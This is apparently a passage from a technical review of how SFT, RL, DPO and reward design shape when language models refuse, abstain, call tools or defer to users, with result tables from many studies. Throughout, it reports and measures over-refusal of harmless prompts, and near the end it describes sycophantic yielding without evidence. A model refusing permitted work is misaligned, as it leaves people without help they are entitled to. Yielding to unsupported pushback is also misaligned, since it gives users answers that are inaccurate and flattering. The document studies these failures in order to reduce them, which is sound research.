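### Refusal triggers

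Most of the words in a harmful prompt are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?", where asking for help and making a video are both harmless. Using SFT to train a model to refuse this prompt can strengthen the link between refusal and any feature of the prompt, including the harmless ones. The paper calls a harmless feature a refusal trigger if it comes to elicit refusal in this way. In this report's terms, a refusal trigger is a proxy cue that comes from the harmful half of the training data.

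To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove only the harm from each harmful training prompt. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help legally retrieving documents from one. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o then reworded each one into three versions, each further from the original than the last. The furthest version in this example asks only how to obtain documents safely in an office.

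Before training, a version of Llama 3 that refuses very little refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts and 2.0% of the most distant rewordings. After SFT on harmful prompts alone, it refused 100% and 96%. Those rates look more like blanket refusal than reliance on triggers, because a model that refused everything would have about the same rates. A run in which harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss gives better evidence of reliance on triggers. That model refused 71% of the rewritten prompts and 45% of the most distant rewordings, so its refusals depended on how closely a prompt resembled the training data.

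Xue and colleagues also compared the internal representations of everyday prompts with those of the triggers. The prompts that a fine-tuned model refused were closer to the triggers than the prompts it answered were. This is only a correlation, but it fits the behavioral result.

### Matched harmless prompts under three training methods

If triggers cause over-refusal, training the model to answer harmless prompts that contain them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless examples, each combined with the same harmful ones. One was a generic set of about 22,000 Alpaca instructions, and the other was a matched set of only 248 examples built from the rewritten prompts. They ran the comparison with SFT and with RL, which used a rule-based reward and a KL penalty, and started from the same Llama 3 model each time.

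| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | Before training | SFT, generic | SFT, matched | RL, generic | RL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dialogue | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Grade-school math | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| **Harmful prompts answered (SORRY-Bench)** | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

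The choice of loss made almost no difference on the hard OR-Bench prompts. With generic data, SFT and RL both led the model to refuse nearly everything. Switching to matched data cut refusals by 41 percentage points under each method. The same switch cut refusals by 45 points under prefilled SFT, where each training refusal follows a few words of compliance so that the model learns to stop even after it has begun to help. The prefilled runs used Llama 2, so their absolute rates are not comparable with the others.

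On the math problems, however, the SFT model refused 96% and the RL model refused none, although both were trained on the same generic data. SFT did increase refusal somewhat more overall, since the SFT model answered 1.4% of harmful prompts and the RL model answered 8.2%, but that gap seems too small to explain the difference on math. One possible reason is the KL penalty, which keeps the RL model close to its old behavior on the harmless training prompts. Another is that RL trains on the model's own responses, which may change the shared parameters less. Xue and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so we can't tell these explanations apart from their results.

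The SFT figures are also unusually bad. Bianchi and colleagues trained models on a similar mixture of Alpaca instructions and refusals, and those models still answered general instructions. Xue and colleagues may have made blanket refusal worse by how they weighted or repeated the harmful examples. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which adds some error.

With matched data, the share of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that the model answered rose from 1.4% to 8.0% under SFT and from 8.2% to 25.3% under RL. The model still over-refused the hard prompts more than three times as often as before training.

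Harmless training examples prevent more needless refusals when they are closer to the original triggers. Xue and colleagues repeated the SFT run with reworded triggers as the harmless data. After training with the original triggers, the model refused 21% of general dialogue prompts. That rose to 55% with moderately distant rewordings and 60% with the most distant ones, about the same as with the generic Alpaca data. This is close to a direct test of context contrast, because the loss and the harmful prompts stayed the same.

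### How harmful examples pull on look-alikes

Besides identifying triggers, the features that harmful and harmless prompts share, researchers have studied how training on one prompt changes the response to another. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured this with the kernel from Ren and Sutherland's analysis, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The kernel between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high before SFT and stayed high throughout, so SFT did little to separate them. Refusals also became more likely on ordinary prompts. In a small Qwen model from Alibaba, their combined probability on these prompts was about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, much like the early rise in the toy model.

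A high kernel explains why training shifts look-alikes toward refusal when no examples in the data counteract the shift. Chen and colleagues asked why over-refusal persists even when the training data include look-alikes paired with helpful answers. They computed the gradient of the loss for individual examples in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients for harmful prompts pointed in similar directions, and a few directions accounted for most of their combined size. The gradients for look-alikes and ordinary prompts varied much more in direction.

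Training steps in the same direction add up. A hundred steps of length 1 in one direction move the parameters by 100, but a hundred steps at right angles to one another move them by only 10. Harmful prompts could have a larger combined effect than an equal number of harmless look-alikes because their gradients are more alike. Chen and colleagues suggest that this similarity arises because refusals are so repetitive. If so, it comes partly from the choice of target responses, and more varied refusals should reduce it.

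To see the effect on a particular look-alike x, define its refusal margin as

m = log π(refusal | x) − log π(helpful answer | x)

The margin rises when training makes a refusal more likely relative to the helpful answer. Let h be the average gradient of the loss on harmful examples. Let g_r be the gradient that x would produce if its target were a refusal, and g_a the gradient it produces with the correct, helpful target. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples alone changes the margin by approximately

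Δm ≈ η · ⟨g_r − g_a, h⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. So the harmful step makes the model more likely to refuse x if the step is more similar to training the model to refuse x than to training it to answer x.

Chen and colleagues split this product into two parts. Let P be the projection onto the few directions that dominate the harmful gradients, which they call the refusal subspace, and let I be the identity, so that I − P keeps everything else. Then

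A = ⟨P(g_r − g_a), P h⟩ and R = ⟨(I − P)(g_r − g_a), (I − P) h⟩

and Δm ≈ η · (A + R). Their result is that if A > |R|, the margin rises for any sufficiently small η. They argue that the condition will usually hold, because h lies mostly inside the refusal subspace and R is therefore small. In the Llama 2 model, harmful gradients were indeed more similar to g_r than to g_a.

The inequality follows from calculus and would hold for any model, so the empirical evidence comes from the measured gradients. It also describes only a step on harmful examples. Real training includes steps on the look-alikes with their correct targets, and those usually lower the margin. The analysis shows that a pull toward refusal exists, but not that it outweighs the effect of those other steps. In practice, the net effect varied by model. Ordinary SFT that included correctly labeled look-alikes raised the share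 of hard OR-Bench prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 26% to 66%, but lowered the share for Google's Gemma-7B-it from 62% to 58%.

### Separating look-alikes before and during training

Before refusal training begins, Lu and colleagues try to weaken the link a model makes between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. Their method, DCR (discernment via contrastive refinement), adds a training stage that uses 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts. A contrastive loss at a middle layer pulls together the internal representations of prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those of different kinds, while the later layers stay frozen. The model then goes through ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses.

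They compared DCR with SFT alone and with SFT on a training set that included the same 250 look-alikes. The table gives the share of 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that each model answered.

| Model | SFT | SFT with look-alikes added | DCR, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

With DCR, the two larger models responded safely to harmful prompts at rates within two percentage points of SFT alone. The smallest model's rate rose from 72% to 81%. However, DCR reduced some other abilities. Llama-3-8B's score on one test of science knowledge fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model chose its general answers over the SFT model's only 46% of the time.

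The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, even though both methods used the same look-alikes. DCR also used 500 extra harmful prompts, and its first stage trained on little besides harmful prompts and look-alikes, whereas look-alikes made up only about 1% of the SFT mixture. Part of DCR's advantage may therefore come from more training on the difference between harmful prompts and look-alikes.

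Results from Chen and colleagues fit this explanation. They retrained both DCR and SFT on just 500 examples, 100 of which were look-alikes. DCR then led SFT by 3 to 7 percentage points on hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 14 to 26 points in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. The two studies also used different models, so the amount of look-alike data may not fully explain the smaller gap.

GOAL, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, works during SFT. It collects the gradients of harmful examples and finds their ten dominant directions. Whenever training reaches a look-alike, GOAL subtracts the part of its gradient that lies along those directions:

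g_new = g_a − P g_a

GOAL leaves the gradients from harmful prompts unchanged because the model needs them to learn refusal. It therefore doesn't remove the pull in the inequality above, and only prevents the correcting steps from moving along the refusal directions. A contrastive loss then separates the final-layer representations of harmful prompts from those of their harmless look-alikes.

| Share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Before training | SFT with look-alikes | SFT plus projection | SFT plus contrastive loss | GOAL (both) |
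|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 62% | 58% | 66% | 64% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26% | 66% | 72% | 69% | 77% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20% | 59% | 70% | 66% | 73% |

GOAL's safety scores were about the same as SFT's or slightly higher. All four fine-tuned versions of each model were trained on the same kinds of look-alikes, so the difference between SFT and GOAL measures the effect of GOAL's altered gradients. On harmless requests, GOAL improved on SFT by 11 to 14 points in every model. SFT improved on the original model by about 39 points in both Llama 2 models but not at all in Gemma. The data therefore accounted for most of the improvement in the models that originally refused most.

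GOAL also did well on benchmarks that supplied no training examples. On OKTest, a set of 300 harmless prompts containing alarming words, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 76% before training, 92% after SFT and 97% after GOAL.

### DPO and false refusals in Hausa

The comparisons so far concern SFT and RL. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) appear to show that DPO sharply reduced over-refusal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful prompts translated into Hausa, a West African language, using a "gold" set of 3,000 examples that people had corrected and a "silver" set of 7,000 raw machine translations. They applied SFT to the preferred responses, then DPO to the preferred and rejected ones. They used Google's Gemini to judge the results on 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones.

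| Training | False refusals | Helpfulness on harmless prompts (0 to 1) | Language quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, gold | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| SFT then DPO, gold | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, gold and silver | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| SFT then DPO, gold and silver | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse, but their data make the second claim doubtful. All the prompts came from harm categories in an English safety dataset, and the paper describes no harmless prompts in the DPO pairs. The silver pairs compared two safe responses. If the DPO pairs included no harmless prompts, as appears to be the case, they gave the model no direct information about where refusal should stop.

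Another possible explanation is that DPO undid the SFT. The table shows that after DPO, the model was close to its untrained state on every measure and had lost almost all the fluency that SFT had added. The sample responses fit this explanation. When asked in Hausa what "dahu" (a millet dish) is, both the untrained model and the DPO models answered in Chinese. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, they all rambled about the shop without refusing. The judge counted incoherent text as safe, which is how every version reached a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts.

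Likelihood displacement could cause such a reversal, since DPO can make preferred responses less probable, especially when the two responses in a pair are similar. If the SFT changes were not carried over correctly to the DPO stage, the results would look much the same. In either case, the fall from 40.5% to 11.0% is weak evidence that contrasting preferred and rejected responses teaches a model when to refuse. A proper test would compare a DPO run that includes harmless prompts in its pairs with an SFT run on the same prompts.

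### Rules as rewards

RL can penalize a false refusal directly, but only if the reward scores it low. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found that this can easily fail. They asked trained annotators at OpenAI to rate four responses to each of several thousand safety-related prompts, trained a reward model on the ratings and ran PPO. The resulting model refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation set.

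The model refused everything because the safety ratings, which made up 1% of the reward model's training data, included too few bad refusals. Only about a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their low-rated responses, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It gave refusals of harmless prompts nearly the same score as helpful answers. The researchers then replaced one of the poorer responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal, and the next model no longer refused everything. The RL algorithm and the prompts had not changed, so the improvement came from the change to the reward model's training data.

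Their alternative skips the ratings. Researchers write simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" or "complies with the request". A grader model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true. The total reward is

r(x, y) = r_helpful(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

where r_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. A small fitting step chooses the weights wᵢ so that better responses to a prompt score higher than worse ones. Which responses count as better depends on the kind of prompt. A brief, polite refusal ranks highest for a request for criminal advice, and near the bottom for a request to classify a text about crime.

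Mu and colleagues compared this reward with the corrected human ratings, using the same RL prompts, about half of which called for a full answer. Human evaluators judged the results.

| Reward | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules reduced false refusals from about 15% to 3%, with a small loss of safety. On harder, real user requests for unsafe content, 4% of the rule-trained model's responses were unsafe, compared with 0.2% with human ratings and 31% with the helpfulness reward alone. The two safety-trained models also had different SFT examples, so the reward may not be the only cause of the drop in false refusals. But when the researchers added the rules to the overcautious reward trained on human ratings in a smaller model, false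 refusals fell by 16 percentage points.

In other runs, the results of RL still depended on the prompts and the quality of the grader. Raising the proportion of prompts that called for refusal made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Smaller graders, which were much less accurate at judging the statements, also led to more false refusals. In these experiments, RL limited false refusals because training included many harmless requests and the grader could identify them.

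### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

In all the methods above, whether the model should refuse depends on the prompt. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that this makes models too sensitive to wording. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. It answered the one phrased as an engineering calculation and refused the one that began by asking how to light the compound at a distance.

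Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the response instead. In the RL stage, one grader rates its safety s between 0 and 1 and another rates its helpfulness h on the same scale. The reward is the product:

r = h · s

Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness (h) and 1 for safety (s), a dangerous set of instructions scores h = 1 and s = 0, and a general explanation without the dangerous details scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards, h × s, are 0.1, 0 and 0.6, so the general explanation earns the most. For a harmless question, a full answer could earn 1, while a refusal would still earn only 0.1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so a refusal that explains itself and suggests safe alternatives can also score well. The prompt still matters in one respect, because under OpenAI's policy the model should decline when a user openly states an intention to cause harm. *ALTSTEER*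 (2026) describes a wider move in the field from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on harmless and openly malicious ones. In a separate test, human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

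These gains are weaker evidence about over-refusal than they seem. On a scale from 1 to 4, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless ones. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, a refusal with safety advice 2, and a refusal with useful alternatives 3. A model could therefore gain a point or more on malicious prompts by adding advice or alternatives to its refusals, while still refusing just as often.

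The matched models also differed in their SFT targets and their RL reward. During SFT, the new model learned to choose among a full answer, a partial answer within safety limits, and a refusal with alternatives. The refusal-trained model learned only to comply or refuse. To measure the product reward's separate effect, researchers would need to train a third model with the new SFT targets and the old reward.

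## Does preference training teach when to abstain or call a tool better than imitation does?

Researchers can check whether a model can answer a trivia question, or needs a calculator for a sum, by having it try, while the harmfulness of a request is often a matter of judgment. They can therefore count both needless and missing abstentions (saying "I don't know") and tool calls exactly. In the experiments in this section, preference training usually balanced the two kinds of error better than SFT. But the data or the training stages usually differed too, and in the earliest experiment SFT did better on a second set of questions.

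### Finding out what a model knows

Whether a model should say "I don't know" depends on what it learned in pre-training, which the prompt alone doesn't reveal. For example, the wording of a question about a minor battle doesn't show whether a particular model learned the date. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, therefore labeled questions by testing the model. They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. By this strict rule, the model knew the answers to 45% of the test questions.

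For SFT, Cheng and colleagues used one of the model's own correct answers as the target for each known question. The target for each unknown question was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. For DPO, they first ran SFT on half of the questions, then built preference pairs from the resulting model's responses to the other half. In these pairs, a correct answer was preferred to "I don't know" on known questions, and "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer on unknown ones. Both methods therefore had examples of when to answer and when to abstain, drawn from the same pool of questions.

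Cheng and colleagues also trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for PPO. They used the same reward model for best-of-ten sampling, in which the SFT model writes ten responses and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

### Better aim, or just more answers?

After SFT, the model answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly and 6.0% incorrectly. It declined the rest, which included 46.2% that it did not know and 19.2% that it did. It declined 84% of the unknown questions but also 43% of the known ones. Almost all of that 43% is leakage, because the original model hardly ever said that it didn't know.

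Cheng and colleagues call a response truthful if it answers correctly or declines a question whose answer the model doesn't know. The table gives each as a share of all questions. The last column covers Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that the researchers did not use in training.

| Method | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Unknown questions declined, TriviaQA | Truthful, TriviaQA | Truthful, Natural Questions |
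|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for "I don't know" | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| Best-of-ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 65.2% |
| SFT with a stated confidence level | 27.4% | 48.6% | 75.9% | 72.3% |

Models trained with any of the three preference methods recovered many of the answers that SFT had suppressed, but they also declined fewer of the questions whose answers they didn't know. On TriviaQA, DPO raised correct answers by 10.7 points over SFT and lowered correct abstentions by 7.6 points. On Natural Questions, where the model knew only a quarter of the answers, correct answers rose by 5.0 points and correct abstentions fell by 8.4. Much of DPO's effect was to make the model more willing to answer, which helps when the model knows many of the answers and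 hurts when it knows few.

These results don't establish that DPO distinguishes known from unknown questions better than SFT does, because the two methods weren't compared at the same rate of declining unknown questions. The rates were 70% and 84%. The total on TriviaQA still rose, which suggests some real improvement, but the scoring is lenient. A question that the model got right nine times out of ten counts as unknown, so the model earns credit whether it declines the question or answers it correctly. Cheng and colleagues also give no score for the half-trained SFT model from which DPO started, so part of the difference could come from the DPO model having had less SFT.

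DPO also needed some imitation to work. With the DPO loss alone, the truthful rate on TriviaQA was 66.1%, no better than prompting. Adding an SFT term with a weight of 0.01 raised it to 77.9%. Without that term, the model sometimes garbled the "I don't know" sentence, possibly because of likelihood displacement. The scoring may exaggerate the damage, since a response counted as an abstention only if it contained the exact sentence.

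The last row of the table is a model trained by SFT with context contrast. Cheng and colleagues made ten versions of the dataset, each requiring a different number of the model's ten answers to be right, from one to ten, for a question to count as known. They put a matching confidence level in each prompt and trained on all the versions together, so the same question could have an answer as its target at one level and "I don't know" at another. This model was the most truthful on Natural Questions, but it also answered the fewest questions correctly.

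Labels mattered more than the choice between SFT and DPO. When Cheng and colleagues ran SFT on labels made for a different model, Mistral-7B, the truthful rate on TriviaQA fell from 74.8% to 69.0%, and the model declined to answer 61% of the questions it knew. With labels made for Baichuan2-7B, the truthful rate was 61.9% and the model declined 81% of the questions it knew. Those datasets also contained more "I don't know" targets, so mismatched knowledge is not the only cause of the drop. Still, labels made for another model can only teach a model to use the kind of question as a proxy for difficulty, rather than to consult its own knowledge.

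### Rewards that separate abstention from error

RL has no need for labels that say which questions a model knows, because a grader can check each answer. But a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives the model no reason to abstain, since a guess sometimes pays and "I don't know" never does. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the cost of an error. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

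p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 100, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, it should answer only above 99%. The reward sets the threshold for answering, which Cheng and colleagues set by requiring ten correct answers out of ten.

RL methods that subtract the average reward of a group of samples teach the same boundary. Suppose a fraction c of the sampled responses to a question are correct, a fraction w are wrong and the rest are abstentions. The average reward is c − λw. An abstention earns 0, so subtracting the average gives it a score of λw − c. That score is positive exactly when the fraction of attempted answers that are correct is below λ / (1 + λ). The table shows this for groups of eight responses, with λ = 1.

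| Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Relative score of abstaining, errors earn 0 | Relative score of abstaining, errors earn −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

When errors earn 0, the relative score of abstaining is never positive, so training can only discourage it. *TruthRL* (2025) found that abstention quickly fell to nearly zero with the two-level reward, while the three-level reward preserved it. With the three-level reward, abstention became more common over training in groups with no correct answer and less common in groups with at least one. The RL method was the same for both, so the difference came from the reward.

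A well-designed reward can still produce too much abstention. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse" under fixed three-level rewards. Groups of samples containing only wrong answers and abstentions always favor abstaining, and these groups dominated what the model learned about when to abstain. The mixture of questions therefore matters, as it does in SFT. If the model abstains in every sample for a question it could answer, all the rewards are equal and don't push it to start answering again.

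The opposite problem arises if the model never abstains before RL, because RL then has no abstentions to reward. SFT can supply them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that SFT on abstentions before RL can help a model abstain on more of the questions where it should, if developers apply it carefully. It also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

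The boundary between answering and abstaining can also depend on the prompt. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user states a risk score t between 0 and 1, and the reward for abstaining is 2t − 1. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Cheng and colleagues similarly added a confidence level to their SFT prompts. In both cases, the user can change how cautious the model is without retraining it.

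### Near-miss questions about tools

A tool is a program, such as a weather service or a database search, that a model can run by writing a command. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models recognize when their tools are not enough. Its benchmark offers four types of response: answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or say that the question is beyond the available tools. The benchmark includes only questions that require a tool, so a direct answer is always made up.

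Each original question produced three test items. The first was the question unchanged, for which calling the tool is right. For the second, another language model rewrote the question to leave out one piece of information that the tool requires, so the right response is to ask for it. For the third, the same model wrote a related question that the tool cannot answer, such as a request for students' grades when the tool is a database of student records that doesn't include grades. The second and third items therefore change the question while keeping the tool the same, which tests whether the model's behavior depends on context.

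Ross and colleagues built training data the same way from a different source and trained two Nvidia models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the baseline with SFT on existing tool-calling data. For a second version, they added the near-miss examples to the SFT data. For a third, they trained the baseline further with reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which is similar to DPO but also accounts for how much better the preferred response is. The last two columns of the table come from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

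| Model and training | When2Call accuracy | Chose a tool call when no tools were available | Left irrelevant tools alone | Made the correct tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline SFT | 47.8% | 16% | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| 4B, SFT with near misses | 67.8% | 4.3% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| 4B, RPO with near misses | 69.1% | 1.9% | 77.4% | 54.0% |
| 8B, baseline SFT | 49.1% | 19% | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| 8B, SFT with near misses | 68.2% | 7.0% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
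| 8B, RPO with near misses | 70.0% | 1.2% | 78.1% | 62.5% |

SFT made both models better at ignoring irrelevant tools but worse at calling the right ones. RPO led to a larger improvement and a smaller decline, with no decline in the 8B model. This is stronger evidence than the TriviaQA result, because a general shift toward or away from calling tools cannot explain why RPO did better than SFT on both.

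### Was it the preference training?

The SFT and RPO runs differed in their data as well as their loss. Half of the RPO data consisted of extra pairs in which both responses were tool calls, one correct and one with a missing or wrong detail. These pairs teach the model how to call a tool, which is the skill measured in the last column, rather than when to call one. They could explain why RPO preserved correct calling and SFT did not. The overall share of tool calls is a less likely explanation because it was similar in both runs, at about two thirds of the SFT targets and roughly 70% of the preferred responses in the RPO pairs.

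The order of training also differed: the SFT model was trained on the near misses mixed with everything else, while the RPO model completed baseline SFT first and then a separate stage focused on tools. To separate these effects, researchers could give the baseline model a second stage of SFT on the preferred responses from the same pairs. If that model matched the RPO model, the benefit would come from the data and the order, not from the rejected responses.

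The experiment still gives an upper bound on what the preference loss contributed. For the 8B model, adding near misses to SFT raised When2Call accuracy by 19.1 points, and RPO added another 1.8. For not calling irrelevant tools, the near misses added 24.7 points and RPO another 17.1. RPO's lead over SFT was larger when the models wrote their own responses instead of scoring four prepared ones. A judge model graded the written responses on a 100-point scale that weighs the response types equally. The 8B model scored 57.1 after SFT and 66.1 after RPO, and the 4B model scored 48.6 and 64.3.

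Ross and colleagues also tried easier counterexamples, made by randomly pairing tools with unrelated instructions. These improved the 4B model's When2Call score but made it call tools too rarely. A model that can reject obviously irrelevant tools may also still do poorly on near misses. xLAM, an existing 7-billion-parameter model, avoided calling irrelevant tools 79.8% of the time but scored only 42.7% on When2Call.

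In longer tasks, preference training has added a little to what SFT achieved. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with SFT on verified examples of multi-step tool use. They then returned it to selected points in its own attempts, let it try alternative actions, ran each attempt to the end and used the outcomes to choose which actions DPO should prefer. SFT raised scores on three benchmarks by 30 to 36 points, and DPO added 2 to 3 more. These benchmarks measure whether the model completes the task, so the gains might have little to do with avoiding unnecessary calls.

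Training on close variants can also help without any rejected responses. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on instructions that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". They wrote nine variants of each of 541 prompts, some of which changed the requirement slightly, for example to "around 450 words". A model passed a group only if it followed the original prompt and all nine variants. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed only 78.4% of the groups.

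They then ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 312 steps, once with general Alpaca instructions and once with new variants of the benchmark's prompts. The pass rate declined gradually with Alpaca and rose above 45% with the variants. Since both runs used the same loss, the improvement must come from the training examples, but the similarity of the prompts may not be the only cause. A stronger model wrote the responses to the variants, retrying until it met the requirements. The researchers removed only exact copies of test prompts, so some training prompts may have been nearly identical to test ones.

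### Models that can tell but do not act

Two-sided SFT does not always change when a model acts. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a suitable tool is always available but only some tasks require it. For example, a model needs no tool to add 20 and 20, but it needs one to multiply numbers in the trillions. They labeled 900 training tasks by whether the model could solve them without the tool, much as Cheng and colleagues had labeled trivia questions. For SFT, they used the model's own direct solution when it had succeeded and a complete run with the tool when it had failed.

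In the three models Sun and colleagues trained, SFT raised accuracy by two to three points. Tool calls fell by 18% in the smallest model but rose slightly in the other two. With 6,000 examples instead of 900, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model still averaged 1.00 calls per task, compared with 0.94 before training. These totals could miss an improvement, because a drop in needless calls could cancel a rise in useful ones. The training was also light. The 900-example runs lasted two epochs, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs on nearly 79,000 examples and changed their model's behavior greatly. Sun and colleagues did not test a preference method, but they note that a stronger objective might succeed.

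The models did have the information they needed to decide when to call a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal values, to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would need a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the probe scored the first higher 89% to 96% of the time across six models. They then started the model's response with a sentence based on the probe's prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." In the Qwen model, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy only from 89.2% to 88.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy fell by almost ten points.

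Dong and colleagues found a similar gap. A probe of a model's internal state, used to predict whether the model would follow an instruction, ranked pairs correctly about 76% of the time. The model's stated confidence did so 52% to 55% of the time, close to chance.

A missing cue is therefore unlikely to explain why SFT failed to reduce calls. In the toy model's terms, c was available, but training did not give it enough weight. However, the probe may rely on a proxy cue, such as the size of the numbers in a problem. When Sun and colleagues applied the probe without retraining to six sets of ordinary factual questions, its rankings were correct only 68% to 80% of the time.

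More recent models also misjudge when they need help. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a web search tool and asked them to describe people, places and other entities. Llama-3.2-3B searched every time and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B never did, so neither model's choice depended on the entity. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the entities, close to the 39% that would have been best in hindsight, but often for the wrong ones. It scored 0.85, the same as with no searches, while the best choices in hindsight would have scored 0.94. Part of that gap is luck, since hindsight always picks the better of two results that vary from run to run.

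## Can a model learn to resist pressure and still accept good corrections?

Deference means changing an answer to match what someone else says. It is useful when that person gives a good reason. When a model goes along with a user's view without one, researchers call it sycophancy. Training against sycophancy is difficult because good and bad deference both look like a model replacing its answer with someone else's. In the experiments so far, training a model only to resist has usually made it worse at accepting corrections, with either SFT or DPO. Adding examples of good corrections restores much of that ability, but often not all of it.

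### The same change for two reasons

Ma and colleagues give an example of each kind of change. In the first, a user asks for Brendan Canty's occupation and the model correctly answers that he is a musician. The user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model changes its answer to poet. This is unsupported yielding, because the user gave no evidence.

In the second, the user asks who composed Violin Concerto No. 1, and the model names Tchaikovsky. The user then provides a reference note about Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1 in G minor, and the model switches to Bruch. This is rational updating, and the intended cue is the evidence in the user's second message.

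### Training for one side at a time

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) gave an early demonstration of what happens when a model is trained only to resist persuasion or only to accept it. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some after being told to persuade and others after being told to accept or resist persuasion. This produced a tree of possible conversations. A reply earned one point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. Two replies to the same message with different scores became a preference pair.

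Some pairs therefore rewarded resisting a false claim, and others rewarded accepting a true one. The researchers trained one version of Llama-3.1-70B on the accepting pairs, one on the resisting pairs, and one on an equal mix, which they call persuasion-balanced training. Each version went through SFT on the preferred replies and then DPO.

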